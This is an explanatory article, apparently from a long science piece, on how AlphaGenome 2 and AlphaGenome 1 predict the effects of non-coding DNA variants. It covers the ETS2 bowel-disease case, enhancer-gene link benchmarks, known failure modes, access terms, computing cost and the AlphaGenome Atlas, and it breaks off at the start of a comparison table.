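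This evidence was still only correlational, so the researchers used CRISPR to cut the roughly 1,850-letter enhancer out of human monocytes, then exposed the cells to inflammatory signals. *ETS2* activity was much lower than in unedited cells, which confirmed the link between the enhancer and the gene.

Fine-mapping couldn't identify the causal variant because people inherit the candidates together so often. The group therefore tested short sequences from the region in inflammatory macrophages, using a massively parallel reporter assay. The best candidate was rs2836882, whose risk letter, G, produced more reporter activity than the alternative, A. The variant lies where PU.1, a transcription factor that macrophages depend on, binds DNA. In cells from people with one copy of each letter, more PU.1 bound to the copy with the G. Both copies are in the same nucleus, so differences between people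 or samples can't explain the result.

To test the fifth premise, the researchers disrupted the *ETS2* gene in macrophages, which then released less of several inflammatory proteins. When they added extra *ETS2* RNA to resting macrophages, the cells entered an inflammatory state like the one in diseased tissue. These cells also made more TNF and IL-23, two proteins that existing drugs for bowel disease block.

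The group then searched a database of how compounds change gene activity for drugs that would reverse the effects of *ETS2*, and found a class called MEK inhibitors. These drugs reduced inflammation in cultured macrophages and in gut samples from patients. They act on a different protein in the same pathway as *ETS2*, so tracing a variant to a gene, even with every step established, doesn't always identify the protein a drug should bind.

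### Thirty minutes and a year and a half

文婷 reports that Google DeepMind gave AlphaGenome 2 seven suspect variants from this region. The model picked out the one that the experiments had identified, and correctly predicted which gene it affects and in which immune cells. Лищук describes the predicted effect as excessive activation of *ETS2* in gut macrophages. Lee told *Nature* that the calculation took 30 minutes to reach an answer that had taken his own group a year and a half of experiments.

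This case is demanding because the variant is far from the gene. AlphaGenome 2 can take an input of 524,288 letters, the longest that Borzoi, scooby and Decima accept. Centred on the variant, that input covers 262,144 letters in each direction and stops short of *ETS2*. A researcher could shift the window to fit both, but would first have to guess which gene to include. The full million-letter input covers 524,288 letters in each direction, enough to include *ETS2* without a guess.

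What a score means also depends on how far the variant is from the gene. In AlphaGenome 1, the spread of RNA scores fell about 25-fold from variants in promoters to those 100,000 letters away, but the spread of accessibility scores fell only about twofold. If the new model behaves at all similarly, the raw score for *ETS2* can be compared only with scores for variants about as far from their genes.

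The sign of the prediction also needs careful interpretation. The risk letter, G, is the more common one, so the reference genome probably carries it. The software would then score the change from G to A, and the correct prediction for *ETS2* expression would be negative, even though the disease mechanism is an increase in expression.

Anyone repeating the analysis can test whether the predicted change in *ETS2* depends on PU.1 by comparing cell types. Monocytes, neutrophils and, at lower levels, B cells also make PU.1, so some predicted effect in them would be reasonable. The cells that line the gut don't normally make it, so if AlphaGenome 2 predicted the same change there, the prediction would probably depend on something other than PU.1. A second check is in silico mutagenesis around rs2836882, which should show that the predicted effect depends on the sequence where PU.1 binds.

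Such an analysis can also cover cells that are hard to study. Gut macrophages are difficult to collect and edit, so much of the laboratory work used macrophages grown from blood monocytes. AlphaGenome 2 made its prediction for gut macrophages directly, but these cells, the most relevant type, also have the fewest experiments to check the prediction against.

### A test with a known answer

AlphaGenome 2 can't have copied the result from the *Nature* paper, because it trained on DNA and laboratory measurements, not on scientific text. Its DNA came from one reference genome per species, so it had no examples of how *ETS2* activity differs between people with a G and people with an A. The training data probably included accessibility or histone marks from macrophages, in which case the model had already learned that this stretch of DNA is active in them. Its prediction that one changed letter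 would alter the activity of a gene 290,000 letters away is more impressive, because it required the model to generalize.

But people chose the test already knowing the answer. A random pick from seven variants is right 14% of the time, so a team that picked randomly in ten such regions would have a 79% chance of at least one success (1 − (6/7)¹⁰). Readers can't tell from a single reported success whether the team tried one region or ten. Getting the gene and the cell type right as well makes luck a much less likely explanation, but a team that knows a disease involves gut inflammation will look at immune cells first, which rules out many wrong answers.

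The comparison of times also overstates the time saved. The model's half hour started with a short list of variants from large GWAS and years of earlier genetics, and covered only the first four premises. It produced only a prediction, which nobody would have known was correct without the laboratory results. The experiments on *ETS2* itself and the search for a drug would still have been necessary.

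A realistic benefit is a better order of experiments. If a laboratory tests seven equally likely variants in random order, it reaches the causal one on the fourth test on average. If it starts with a pick that has a 68% chance of being right and takes the others at random, the average falls to

0.68 × 1 + 0.32 × 4.5 ≈ 2.1 tests

When each test means editing living human cells, saving two of them is worth a good deal more than half an hour of computing.

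Testing predictions for unsolved regions would give far better evidence than rediscovering another known causal variant. Suppose Google DeepMind published its picks for 20 regions, each with seven candidate variants, and laboratories then found the causal ones. Random guessing would get about three right. The chance of getting ten or more right by luck is about 1 in 6,000, so a model that was right half the time would clearly have beaten chance. The failures would also show which kinds of region the model handles poorly.

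### Predicting which enhancer controls which gene

Lee's group could tie the enhancer to *ETS2* because it had contact data and could delete the enhancer. For most regions, researchers have to predict the link. One established approach, activity-by-contact, combines how active an enhancer is with how often it touches a gene's promoter:

share of gene *G* due to enhancer *E* = (*A*_E × *C*_EG) / Σ (*A*_e × *C*_eG)

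*A* is the enhancer's activity, *C* is how often it touches the promoter, and the sum runs over all candidate enhancers near the gene. An enhancer with an activity of 8 and a contact of 0.05 contributes 0.4. If all candidates together contribute 2.0, its share is 20%.

ENCODE-rE2G, the model that Gschwind and colleagues used for their map of enhancers and genes, adds other features and uses weights learned from CRISPR experiments. In *Enhancer-to-Gene (ENCODE rE2G)*, Open Targets, a public platform for research on drug targets, describes how it imports the model's links between enhancers and genes, which come from a mixture of epigenetic datasets. IGVF also lists the links for each gene, with the relevant cell types and a score from 0 (no prediction) to 1 (a confident prediction).

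Such methods rely on laboratory measurements of which DNA is open, so they can't cover cell types where nobody has made those measurements. They also don't use the enhancer's DNA sequence, so they would give the link between the chromosome 21 enhancer and *ETS2* the same score whether the variant position held a G or an A.

A researcher can use a sequence-to-function model to predict the link between an enhancer and a gene by changing the enhancer's sequence and measuring how the gene's predicted activity changes. If shuffling the enhancer's letters lowers that activity from 40 to 30, a 25% loss, the link has a strength of ln(40/30), or 0.29. Testing 100 candidate enhancers this way takes 100 more model runs for each cell type. Replacing the enhancer with a long run of N, the symbol for an unknown letter, is riskier because Google DeepMind has not benchmarked sequences padded with many Ns.

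Gradients are much faster. A gradient gives the slope of the prediction with respect to every input letter at once, and so estimates how much a small change at each position would alter the gene's activity. Adding up the size of the slopes within an enhancer gives a score for its link to the gene:

link score = Σ |∂*y*_G/∂*x*ᵢ| over the positions *i* in the enhancer

Here *y*_G is the predicted activity of the gene and *x*ᵢ is the input at position *i*. AlphaGenome 2's software calculates gradients for inputs of 131,072 or 1,048,576 letters. When centered on the gene, the shorter input covers only about 65,000 letters on each side, so including the *ETS2* enhancer requires the longer one.

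However, a gradient can miss an important enhancer. If an enhancer has two binding sites and either one is enough to keep the gene fully active, damaging one site changes nothing, so the gradients at both are close to zero. Deleting the whole enhancer would still switch the gene off. For an important candidate, it is worth shuffling the full enhancer as well.

### Checking the links against CRISPR experiments

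Gayoso and colleagues report that AlphaGenome 2 links distant enhancers to genes better than the fine-tuned AlphaGenome 1 and specialised single-cell models do, and they call its performance state of the art. Avsec and colleagues found that the first model already came close to an extended version of ENCODE-rE2G, which had the advantage of being trained on CRISPR results.

The standard test uses the CRISPR experiments that Gschwind and colleagues collected, in which only 4.5% of the tested pairs (471 of 10,356) proved to be real links. A model that predicted no links would be right 95.5% of the time, so overall accuracy is a poor measure. Researchers use precision and recall instead. Suppose a model finds 330 of the 471 real links and also picks 220 false ones. Its recall is 70% (330 of 471) and its precision is 60% (330 of 550), about 13 times the precision of random guessing.

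To compare models without choosing a cutoff, researchers calculate precision at every level of recall and take the area under the curve. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.045 on these data. Ranking links by distance alone scores much higher than random, because most real links are short. A model could therefore score well overall and still miss nearly every link as long as the one to *ETS2*, so a fair test also has to report results separately for near and far enhancers.

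Some of the 9,885 negative pairs may be real links that the experiment was too weak to detect. If silencing an enhancer lowers a gene's activity by 5% and the measurement can only detect drops of 15% or more, the pair counts as negative, and a model that correctly predicts the small effect loses precision. The gene's other enhancers may also compensate for the silenced one, leaving no drop to measure even though the silenced enhancer would matter under different conditions.

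All of these pairs come from K562 cells, which have an unusually large amount of public data. A model that gave every gene the same enhancers in all cell types could do well on K562 but be unable to tell a macrophage from a neuron. Success in K562 may also overstate how well a model predicts links in a rare cell type with only RNA data. To test cell-type specificity, researchers would have to silence the same enhancers in at least two cell types and check whether the model predicts which links disappear.

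### Links for hundreds of cell types and scores for 7 million variants

Gayoso and colleagues ran AlphaGenome 2 across the genome to build a catalogue of enhancer–gene links in hundreds of human cell types. They focus on links specific to a lineage, a family of related cells such as those that develop from the same blood progenitor. The existing ENCODE-rE2G map already has about 63,000 predicted links per sample. AlphaGenome 2 can add cell types that have RNA data but no accessibility data, although the open DNA in those cells is itself predicted.

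When both catalogues cover a cell type, a link that appears in both deserves more confidence than a link in only one, because one catalogue starts from measured chromatin and the other from DNA sequence. The two are not fully independent, though, because AlphaGenome 2 was also trained on ENCODE data and can repeat errors in those measurements.

The team also scored nearly 7 million variants that are common or associated with a trait. The scores are meant to help researchers annotate a trait with its probable causal variants, the genes they affect, the direction of each effect and the cell states involved. These annotations correspond to the first four premises. The variants make up less than a thousandth of the 9 billion single-letter changes in the AlphaGenome Atlas, but they include most of those a GWAS can detect. A researcher studying a rare variant from a single family would still have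 to run the model.

Calculating the scores in advance saves a lot of repeated work, because AlphaGenome 2 handles one condition at a time. There are 2.1 billion combinations of 7 million variants and 300 conditions. A single processor would need about 67 years to score them all at one second each.

Searching the whole table for the highest scores would be a bad way to find disease variants. If one in a thousand harmless variants passes some cutoff in any given condition, 7 million variants would produce about 7,000 false leads per condition.

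Starting from the disease is safer. For a region like the one on chromosome 21, a researcher would take the credible set from fine-mapping, choose a few cell types that other evidence connects with the disease, and only then look up the scores. Seven variants and five cell types give 35 combinations, and the same cutoff would produce a false lead in at most about 3% of such regions. The catalogue of links can then show whether the top variant lies in an enhancer of the gene whose predicted activity it changes. If the variant doesn't, one of the two predictions is probably wrong.

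According to 文婷, Google DeepMind has also applied AlphaGenome 2 to type 2 diabetes, to narrow down the variants, cells and genes worth testing in experiments. Choosing the cell type is harder than in the *ETS2* case because the disease involves the pancreatic cells that make insulin as well as the liver, muscle and fat that respond to it, and a variant could plausibly act in any of them. If the model predicted that a variant raises one gene's activity in fat and another's in the pancreas, the two predictions would suggest different drug targets. Researchers would need to test the first gene in fat cells and the second in pancreatic cells to choose between them.

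## Where predictions fail and what outside tests show

No outside group appears to have published a test of AlphaGenome 2 in its first three weeks, so the outside evidence comes from tests of AlphaGenome 1 and older models. A basic check for any of these models is to disrupt a gene's promoter in the input DNA. A cell can't copy a gene into RNA without a working promoter, so the predicted RNA should disappear along the gene's whole length. A model could instead predict a loss of activity at the promoter but still predict RNA from the rest of the transcript.

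That mistake would badly distort a whole gene's score, because the recommended expression scorer averages the RNA over all the exons. Suppose a gene has ten exons of equal length, each with a signal of 100, and a broken promoter lowers them all to 5. The score should be ln(5/100), or −3.0. If the model predicts a drop to 10 in the first exon but only to 90 in the other nine, the average is 82 and the score is −0.2. The model would then be predicting an 18% loss when the real loss is 95%, and a researcher who ranks variants by this score could miss one of the most damaging.

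The training data could explain this mistake. In the reference genome, an exon nearly always comes with a working promoter, so a network can predict much of the RNA from the exon's features, such as its splice sites. Distillation on mutated DNA discourages this shortcut only if the teacher models predict less RNA when a promoter is broken. Some of the RNA still predicted after a promoter is broken could be correct, since many genes have a second promoter.

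AlphaGenome 2 may be less likely than AlphaGenome 1 to take this shortcut. An exon has the same sequence in every cell, so it can't alone explain why a gene is active in macrophages and silent in neurons, and AlphaGenome 2 had to predict many more such contrasts in training. Its single-cell output also gives one value per gene, with no exons to average, although the network could still use the shortcut to reach that value. Simulating disrupted promoters in many genes would show how often each model makes this error. For any variant in a promoter, users can run both the CAGE scorer and the expression scorer. If the predicted transcription start signal drops sharply but the gene's predicted RNA barely changes, the RNA score is suspect.

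### Promoters and distant enhancers

Predicted effects can also fade between an enhancer and its gene, and for AlphaGenome 1 there is evidence that they do. The reporter-assay comparison in *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth* found that AlphaGenome 1's expression scores were far too small for distant enhancers. A model with the wrong scale could still rank the variants inside one enhancer correctly, but the results for individual elements give little sign of that:

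| Element | Letters from the gene's start | Predicted spread ÷ measured spread | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *HBB* promoter | 47 | 5.79 | 0.46 |
| *TERT* promoter | 65 | 1.19 | 0.52 |
| *FOXE1* promoter | 328 | 1.80 | −0.02 |
| *BCL11A* enhancer | 58,414 | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| *SORT1* enhancer | 122,967 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| *MYC* enhancer | 335,101 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The median rank correlation is about 0.4 for elements within 500 letters of a gene's start, but 0.13 for the five elements at least 10,000 letters away. The preprint's conclusion that AlphaGenome 1 ranks variants well within a locus is fair for many promoters but not for these five enhancers.

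C228T, in the *TERT* promoter, is the most common non-coding driver mutation in human cancer. It had the largest effect of 777 single-letter changes measured in glioblastoma cells. AlphaGenome 1 predicted the direction of the effect correctly and ranked the mutation 14th. A laboratory that tested the model's 20 top-ranked changes would have found it, although the preprint treats the ranking as a demotion.

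The comparison was also unfavorable to the model in some ways. For each variant, it used the largest RNA score from about 400 tracks, regardless of cell type, while the assay measured the element on its own in one cell line. Taking the largest of 400 imperfect predictions tends to exaggerate effects, which may explain part of the excess at promoters. An accessibility score would have been closer to what a reporter assay measures.

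GenomicsxAI's *Adapting AlphaGenome to MPRA data* used accessibility scores to test AlphaGenome 1 on another set of reporter-assay variants. Narrowing the scoring window from 501 letters to 384, the length of DNA in the assay, improved the results by 25%, so the wrong window can make the model look worse than it is. AlphaGenome 2's recommended scorer for bulk accessibility also uses 501 letters, so anyone comparing it with a reporter assay should adjust the window first.

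A prediction and an assay result can disagree and both be right. *Promoter mutagenesis and a massively parallel reporter screen of the MAPT locus* tested changes in the promoter of *MAPT*, the gene for the brain protein tau. In one stretch of seven letters, every substitution raised the reporter's activity, but AlphaGenome 1 predicted a strong loss of *MAPT* expression. The stretch is about as long as a splice site and may be one. If so, breaking it could lower the natural gene's RNA but raise the output of a reporter that doesn't depend on that splice. Editing these letters in the natural gene would show whether this explanation is correct.

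Models before AlphaGenome were also weak at long distances. When researchers moved the enhancers of the gene *Sox2* to different distances in simulated DNA, Enformer predicted no effect on the gene. One likely reason is that the number of candidate enhancers grows much faster with distance than the number of real ones. A network can keep its average error low by giving all distant candidates little weight, including those that control the gene.

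AlphaGenome 2 may have improved here, since Gayoso and colleagues report that it links distant enhancers to genes more accurately. But such a test only checks whether real enhancer-gene pairs score higher than false ones. A model that shrank the effects of all distant enhancers tenfold could rank the pairs perfectly and still underestimate the effect of every variant in those enhancers.

Users of AlphaGenome 1 also noticed that its RNA scores tend to be higher for variants to the left of a gene than for those to the right. Left and right depend only on how geneticists number the chromosome, so this must be an artefact. A researcher can check for it in either model by entering the opposite DNA strand, in reverse order, and seeing whether the predicted effect stays the same.

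### Differences between people

*Toward generalizable and interpretable AI in regulatory genomics* (Nagai, Murphy and colleagues, 2026) concludes that sequence-to-function models do well on parts of the genome they weren't trained on but inconsistently on genetic variation. The problem became widely known in 2023 through two papers in the same issue of *Nature Genetics*: *Personal transcriptome variation is poorly explained by current genomic deep learning models*, by Huang and colleagues, and a benchmark by Sasse and colleagues. Both tested Enformer on the DNA of individual people. For many genes, the people with the highest predicted activity tended to have the lowest measured activity.

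A model can do well on single variants and still fail this test, because errors add up over a whole stretch of DNA. A person differs from the reference at very roughly 1,000 places per million letters. Suppose one of these variants changes a gene's activity by 0.20 on the natural log scale (about 22%), the others do nothing, and the model makes a random error of 0.01 on each. If the errors are independent, their sum is typically

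0.01 × √1,000 ≈ 0.32

The total error is then larger than the real effect, even though the effect is 20 times the error on any one variant.

When Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaGenome 1, it said that it had neither designed nor validated the model for personal genomes. Shen (2025), in *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations*, tested that use on GTEx, which had RNA data from 953 people. For 300 genes, Shen gave the model both copies of each person's DNA, averaged the two predictions and compared the result with the gene's measured activity in each of the person's tissues. The correlation across people was positive in 2,459 of 3,430 gene-tissue combinations (72%), compared with 45% for Enformer, which is slightly worse than chance.

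The improvement was sometimes large. For the gene *CUTALP* in the lung, the correlation went from −0.81 with Enformer to +0.82 with AlphaGenome 1. One common variant, or a group of variants inherited together, often accounts for most of the predictable difference in a gene's activity, so correctly predicting the direction of its effect can turn a negative correlation for that gene into a positive one.

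The 72% probably understates how often AlphaGenome 1 gets the direction right when there is something to predict. Shen deliberately included genes whose activity even a model trained on the donors couldn't predict, and for these the sign is close to random. If 30% of the combinations were like this, half of them would be positive by chance, and the model would be right in about 81% of the rest.

AlphaGenome 1 still did worse overall than much simpler methods. One was Elastic Net, a form of linear regression that gives most variants little or no weight, trained separately for each gene on data from the GTEx donors. AlphaGenome 1 was significantly better than Elastic Net in only 218 combinations, and better than Random Forest, which combines many decision trees, in 63. But these methods need hundreds of donors with data from the right tissue, and they can't predict the effect of a mutation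 that none of the donors carried.

Other groups have trained sequence models on personal genomes, with gains that Shen describes as modest but encouraging. These gains may not extend to other genes, because a model can learn which common variants matter for a particular gene without learning a general rule.

AlphaGenome 2 again learned from reference genomes, so it was never trained directly to predict differences between two people. It did roughly double the share of TenK10K eQTLs whose direction of effect it predicts confidently, which should help with genes that depend on one strong variant. TenK10K is also large enough to repeat Shen's comparison one cell type at a time. Single-cell data would make that comparison cleaner, since one person's bulk lung sample may have more RNA from an immune gene simply because it contains more immune cells.

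Tumours are even harder to predict, because many of their mutations are unique to one patient. *GenVarFormer* (2025) tested Borzoi, not AlphaGenome, on gene activity in breast tumours. Borzoi's predictions had an average correlation of 0.0043 with the differences between samples. Predicting the average activity for each tumour subtype without using DNA gave 0.0749. *GenVarFormer*'s own model, which was trained on tumour mutations, reached 0.2187.

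Even a perfect sequence model would have a correlation well below 1 in such tests. If variants within a million letters account for 10% of the variation in a gene's activity, the best possible correlation is √0.10, or 0.32. The other 90% of the variation comes from the environment, measurement noise and variants elsewhere in the genome.

### A variant on another chromosome

Fetal haemoglobin is a well-understood example of how a variant can affect genes elsewhere in the genome. The gene *BCL11A*, on chromosome 2, makes a protein that keeps the fetal haemoglobin genes *HBG1* and *HBG2*, on chromosome 11, nearly silent in adults. Some people have variants that weaken a *BCL11A* enhancer in the precursors of red blood cells. These cells make less of the protein and therefore more fetal haemoglobin, which makes sickle cell disease milder. An approved gene therapy edits the same enhancer.

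A researcher can give AlphaGenome 2 a million letters around one of these variants and get a prediction for *BCL11A*, but the output won't include *HBG1*. Moving the window to *HBG1* doesn't help, because the variant is no longer in it. The DNA sequence **x** is the same for people with and without the variant, and so is the condition **c**. The predicted effect is therefore

*F*(**x**, **c**) − *F*(**x**, **c**) = 0

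The result would be zero for any variant on chromosome 2, even one that doubled fetal haemoglobin. A longer window would help only if it covered both chromosomes and the network also learned what the BCL11A protein does.

In reality, the effect has two parts:

change in *HBG1* ≈ change in *BCL11A* × response of *HBG1* to *BCL11A*

AlphaGenome 2 can estimate the first part. That part depends on an enhancer inside the gene, about 58,000 letters from its start, and AlphaGenome 1's rank correlation for variants in this enhancer was only 0.12. For the second part, the researcher can simulate mutations in the *HBG1* promoter, where the BCL11A protein binds. Predicted *HBG1* activity should rise when a mutation breaks the binding site, as actual activity does in people who inherit such mutations. But destroying a binding site differs from having 20% less of the protein, so a laboratory would still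 have to measure how *HBG1* responds to smaller changes.

Expression conditioning might get round the problem. A researcher could supply RNA data from cells with a weakened *BCL11A* enhancer and compare the *HBG1* prediction with that for ordinary cells, using the same DNA sequence for both. However, the edited cells already contain more *HBG1* RNA, so the input would already contain the answer. Removing the fetal haemoglobin genes from the data would help only partly, because other genes may change along with them.

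The researcher could instead take RNA data from ordinary cells and lower only the value for *BCL11A*. Changing one gene among thousands might not affect the cell encoder's output, or the encoder might represent the cell as a different type in which *BCL11A* is naturally low. The prediction would then reflect everything else that distinguishes that cell type. Neither version of this workaround appears to have a published test.

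DNA methylation raises the same difficulty. *GIA* (2026) used AlphaGenome 1 to score variants associated with methylation at sites that researchers use to estimate a person's age from blood. Some of these variants are far from those sites. The score can show whether such a variant has an unusual effect on the DNA around it, which may be the first step in changing methylation at the distant site, but it can't show whether the methylation changes as a result.

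### Uses that Google DeepMind has not tested

Google DeepMind has not benchmarked AlphaGenome 2 on species other than human and mouse, synthetic DNA, large structural variants or sequences with many Ns. The software accepts any sequence of A, C, G, T and N of a supported length, so a researcher can still get tracks for a dog gene or a designed enhancer. These tracks may look ordinary because they have the same format as tracks for human DNA.

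Some of what these models learn carries over to other species. GenomicsxAI used the encoder from AlphaGenome 1 to predict the activity of fruit fly enhancers with state-of-the-art accuracy, but first trained a new output on measurements from flies. AlphaGenome 2 has no fly conditions, so without similar training it would predict what fly DNA would do in a human or mouse cell.

Large deletions cause a different problem, because they change which stretches of DNA lie next to each other. *A high-penetrance intergenic variant at 9p21 confers melanoma susceptibility* describes a deletion on chromosome 9 that the researchers studied with AlphaGenome 1. To keep the input at 524,288 letters, they padded the shortened sequence with Ns (about 100,000, judging by the coordinates). In a carrier's chromosome, real DNA from beyond the deletion fills that space and may bring an enhancer closer to a new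 gene. Joining the DNA on either side of the deletion and extending the sequence with the DNA that follows would be more realistic, but AlphaGenome 2 has no benchmark for that either.

Smaller insertions and deletions are a supported use, but laboratories should rerun any AlphaGenome 1 analyses of them from before 14 July 2026, when Google DeepMind fixed a problem with how the model scored them.

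The documented limits also cover users' own single-cell data, if they differ greatly from the training data, and exploratory imputed tracks.

Google DeepMind's terms rule out clinical decisions, even for the uses it has tested. The results for distant enhancers are one reason for caution. If a mutation caused a patient's disease by breaking an enhancer 100,000 letters from the gene it controls, AlphaGenome 1 could give the mutation an expression score near zero, and a clinic that trusted the score would look elsewhere for the cause.

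## Access, precomputed scores and cost

Researchers at universities, non-profit organisations and government bodies can use AlphaGenome 2 free of charge. They send requests to Google DeepMind's servers through an API, an interface that lets one program call another. Companies can use it only through a private preview. Gayoso and colleagues promise to release the source code and model weights after formal publication.

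Toolome, a directory of AI tools for biology, lists the Python package for AlphaGenome 2 under the open-source Apache 2.0 licence. The licence covers only the package, which sends the DNA and the condition to Google and receives the predictions. The model stays on Google's computers.

This matters most for expression conditioning, because the laboratory has to upload gene-activity data from its own cells. A hospital may not allow that for patient samples, especially if it doesn't know which country the data will go to. Newzroom dot Africa found no public information on where Google hosts the API. Remote access also lets the developer change the model between two analyses, whereas a laboratory with its own copy can keep using the same version.

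### Seven months from interface to download

AlphaGenome 1 also started as an API, which Avsec and colleagues launched on 25 June 2025. Google DeepMind released the weights with the *Nature* paper on 28 January 2026. By then, more than 3,000 scientists had used the API, which handled about a million requests a day (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anyone can now download the weights by logging in to Hugging Face and accepting the terms, and Google DeepMind processes access requests immediately.

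SiliconANGLE described the release as open-sourcing the model. However, the terms for the weights forbid commercial use, which open-source licences normally permit.

If AlphaGenome 2 took as long, its weights would be released in June 2027. But the promised release depends on when a journal publishes the paper, and peer review can take much longer.

### What the terms allow

Whether a use counts as non-commercial depends on the purpose of the work as well as the employer. The July 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome API Additional Terms of Service* excluded research on behalf of commercial organisations. A university group could therefore score variants for its own asthma study, but could not score them under contract to a drug company.

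Google DeepMind now forbids using API outputs or Atlas scores to train any machine learning model. The 2025 version of the rule prohibited only training models that predict variant effects in a similar way to AlphaGenome. The new wording appears to rule out some uses that the old wording arguably allowed, such as including AlphaGenome 2 scores among the inputs when training a model to predict which patients will respond to a drug.

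Researchers can still rank variants, plot tracks and choose experiments. It is unclear whether the restriction covers simple statistics, since many people would call a regression that combines several scores machine learning. The restriction hinders research, because AlphaGenome 1 outperformed Borzoi at identifying causal eQTLs only after its developers trained a classifier on its scores, and an outside group would probably need permission to do the same with AlphaGenome 2.

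Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use*, which cover the downloadable weights of AlphaGenome 1, are less restrictive. They also ban training other models, with some exceptions, but they let users publish, share and adapt the outputs.

No version may be used clinically. Researchers may use a score to choose which variants to test in the laboratory, but doctors may not base a diagnosis or treatment on it.

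Companies can use AlphaGenome 1 through Model Garden, Google Cloud's catalogue of AI models. The official documentation refers companies to Model Garden or an email address, but does not specify which version they will get. Toolome could not confirm AlphaGenome 2's commercial terms from a primary source, and Newzroom dot Africa found no public prices or rate limits. Companies that want AlphaGenome 2 have to ask Google for access and a price.

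### The cost of one condition per call

Scoring a variant takes two runs of the network, one for each version of the DNA. AlphaGenome 1 covers every tissue and cell type in those two runs, but AlphaGenome 2 needs two runs for each condition:

runs = 2 × variants × conditions

One variant in 300 cell types therefore takes 600 runs instead of two. Submitting the 300 conditions as one batch saves the user some work but doesn't reduce the computation.

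The difference hardly matters for a few variants in a few cell types, but it does for larger analyses. A researcher with time for 6,000 calls could score 6,000 variants in every tissue with the first model, or 20 variants in 300 cell types with the second. Google DeepMind's *Exploring the genome with AlphaGenome*, which predates AlphaGenome 2, recommends the API for analyses that need thousands of predictions and warns that query rates vary with demand.

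Scoring every possible single-letter change in the genome with AlphaGenome 2 would take too much computing time. There are about 9 billion such changes, because each of 3 billion positions can change to any of three other letters. At one second per variant, AlphaGenome 1 would need 285 years on one processor, or about ten days on 10,000. If AlphaGenome 2 took one second per variant and condition, 300 conditions would take the same 10,000 processors eight and a half years. Žiga Avsec has said that the computing time ruled out using AlphaGenome 2 for a genome-wide catalogue. Its developers scored nearly 7 million selected variants instead.

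### The AlphaGenome Atlas

Google DeepMind built its whole-genome catalogue, the AlphaGenome Atlas, with AlphaGenome 1 and released it on 8 September 2026. For each of the 9 billion changes, it holds thousands of predicted molecular effects across hundreds of human and mouse tissues and cell types. Google DeepMind's Atlas team says the catalogue takes up one petabyte, more than 30 times as much as the AlphaFold Database, the company's collection of predicted protein structures.

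A petabyte divided among 9 billion variants is about 111,000 bytes each, enough for about 28,000 four-byte numbers. AlphaGenome 1 returns about 30,000 scores per variant through the API, so the Atlas seems to contain most of the scores a user could have calculated, although it also stores other data and may compress some of it.

Researchers can search the Atlas on a website without writing code, or query it through the API, which allows more lookups than live predictions. Jonathan Sebat, a psychiatric geneticist at the University of California, San Diego, told Scientific American (*New Google DeepMind atlas could transform our understanding of genetic diseases*) that his laboratory can now "just look up everything" instead of computing it. According to the same article, the Atlas is far less accurate than the AlphaFold Database. Drug companies can use the AlphaFold Database for free but have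 to license the Atlas. In September, Google DeepMind said commercial access through Google Cloud would come soon.

The Atlas inherits the first model's difficulty distinguishing related cells, so looking up a variant in two kinds of T cell will often give nearly the same result. It also omits insertions and deletions, such as the *TAL1* mutation that replaces C with ACG. It doesn't show the combined effect of two variants, because each entry changes only one letter of the reference genome.

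The Atlas also lists the locations of more than 2,500 short DNA patterns that recur across the genome. Julia Zeitlinger and Melanie Weilert at the Stowers Institute used these patterns to distinguish transcription factors that only open the DNA from those that can also switch on genes.

### The AVI score

Each variant has thousands of predictions, so researchers need a way to decide which variants to look at first. The AlphaGenome Variant Impact (AVI) score gives each variant a single number that combines AlphaGenome 1's predictions with those of AlphaMissense, an earlier Google DeepMind model for variants that alter proteins.

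AlphaMissense cannot score a variant in an enhancer, because the variant doesn't change a protein's sequence. AlphaGenome can predict whether a coding variant affects splicing or RNA levels, but not whether the altered protein still works. With a combined score, researchers can rank both kinds of variant together.

The Atlas also breaks each score down into a sum of contributions from categories such as accessibility, splicing and conservation (how little a position has changed during evolution). As an invented example, a score of 2.1 might consist of 1.6 from splicing, 0.4 from conservation and 0.1 from accessibility, so a researcher would look at the splicing tracks first. Another variant could score 2.1 almost entirely because of its effect on a protein, and would need a different experiment.

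The Atlas team reports that the AVI score was the best available on many tests of harmful variants and rare diseases. Laura Covill, Anne O'Donnell-Luria and their colleagues used the score to look for variants that earlier research on unsolved rare diseases had missed. They found one in *DNM1*, a gene strongly linked to epileptic encephalopathy, a group of severe epilepsies that also impair development. According to the underlying predictions, the variant creates a false splice site, so the cell keeps extra RNA and makes an abnormally long protein. Laboratory screens confirmed the prediction and found nearby variants with similar effects.

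This is stronger evidence than the *ETS2* example, because the laboratory confirmation came after the prediction. But the case was favourable, because the gene was already known to cause this kind of disease and a false splice site is a large, local change. The success is only weak evidence of how well the AVI score ranks a variant in an enhancer 100,000 letters from its gene.

### More associations from rare variants

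Gareth Hawkes at the University of Exeter used the Atlas to search for rare non-coding variants that affect the amounts of proteins in the blood. His whole-genome data came from more than 54,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study. A single rare variant has too few carriers to test, so geneticists group several and compare all their carriers with everyone else. Choosing which variants to group is difficult.

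Suppose 200 rare variants lie near a gene, each with five carriers, and 20 of them raise the protein by half a standard deviation while the rest do nothing. With *n* carriers, the standard error is roughly 1/√*n*:

| Variants tested together | Carriers | Average effect | Standard error | Effect ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One that acts | 5 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.1 |
| All 200 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 1.6 |
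| The 20 that act | 100 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 5.0 |
| 20 picked by a model, half of which act | 100 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 2.5 |

Even a model that is wrong about half the variants it picks gives a clearer result than grouping all the variants together, and a perfect model makes the association obvious. Hawkes found 22% more non-coding associations by grouping variants by their predicted molecular effects. Some involve regulatory variants that affect PLA2G7, a protein linked to ageing, and EGLN1, which cells use to sense oxygen.

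If the analysis corrected for the number of groupings tried, the extra associations are evidence for the model, because grouping variants at random would not reveal more of them. They don't show that any particular variant in a group is causal.

Hawkes also tested whether the 1% of non-coding variants with the highest predicted impact were linked to body mass index. He identified 19 regions, which Kohli and Avsec describe as directions for further research. This kind of analysis needs scores for hundreds of millions of variants, so it is practical only with a precomputed catalogue.

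### Choosing between the Atlas and the two models

Google DeepMind recommends AlphaGenome 2 for new analyses, but researchers who don't know which cell types or molecular processes a disease involves should usually start with the AVI score. Avsec told Scientific American that it is a great starting point for them.

| Task | Best choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
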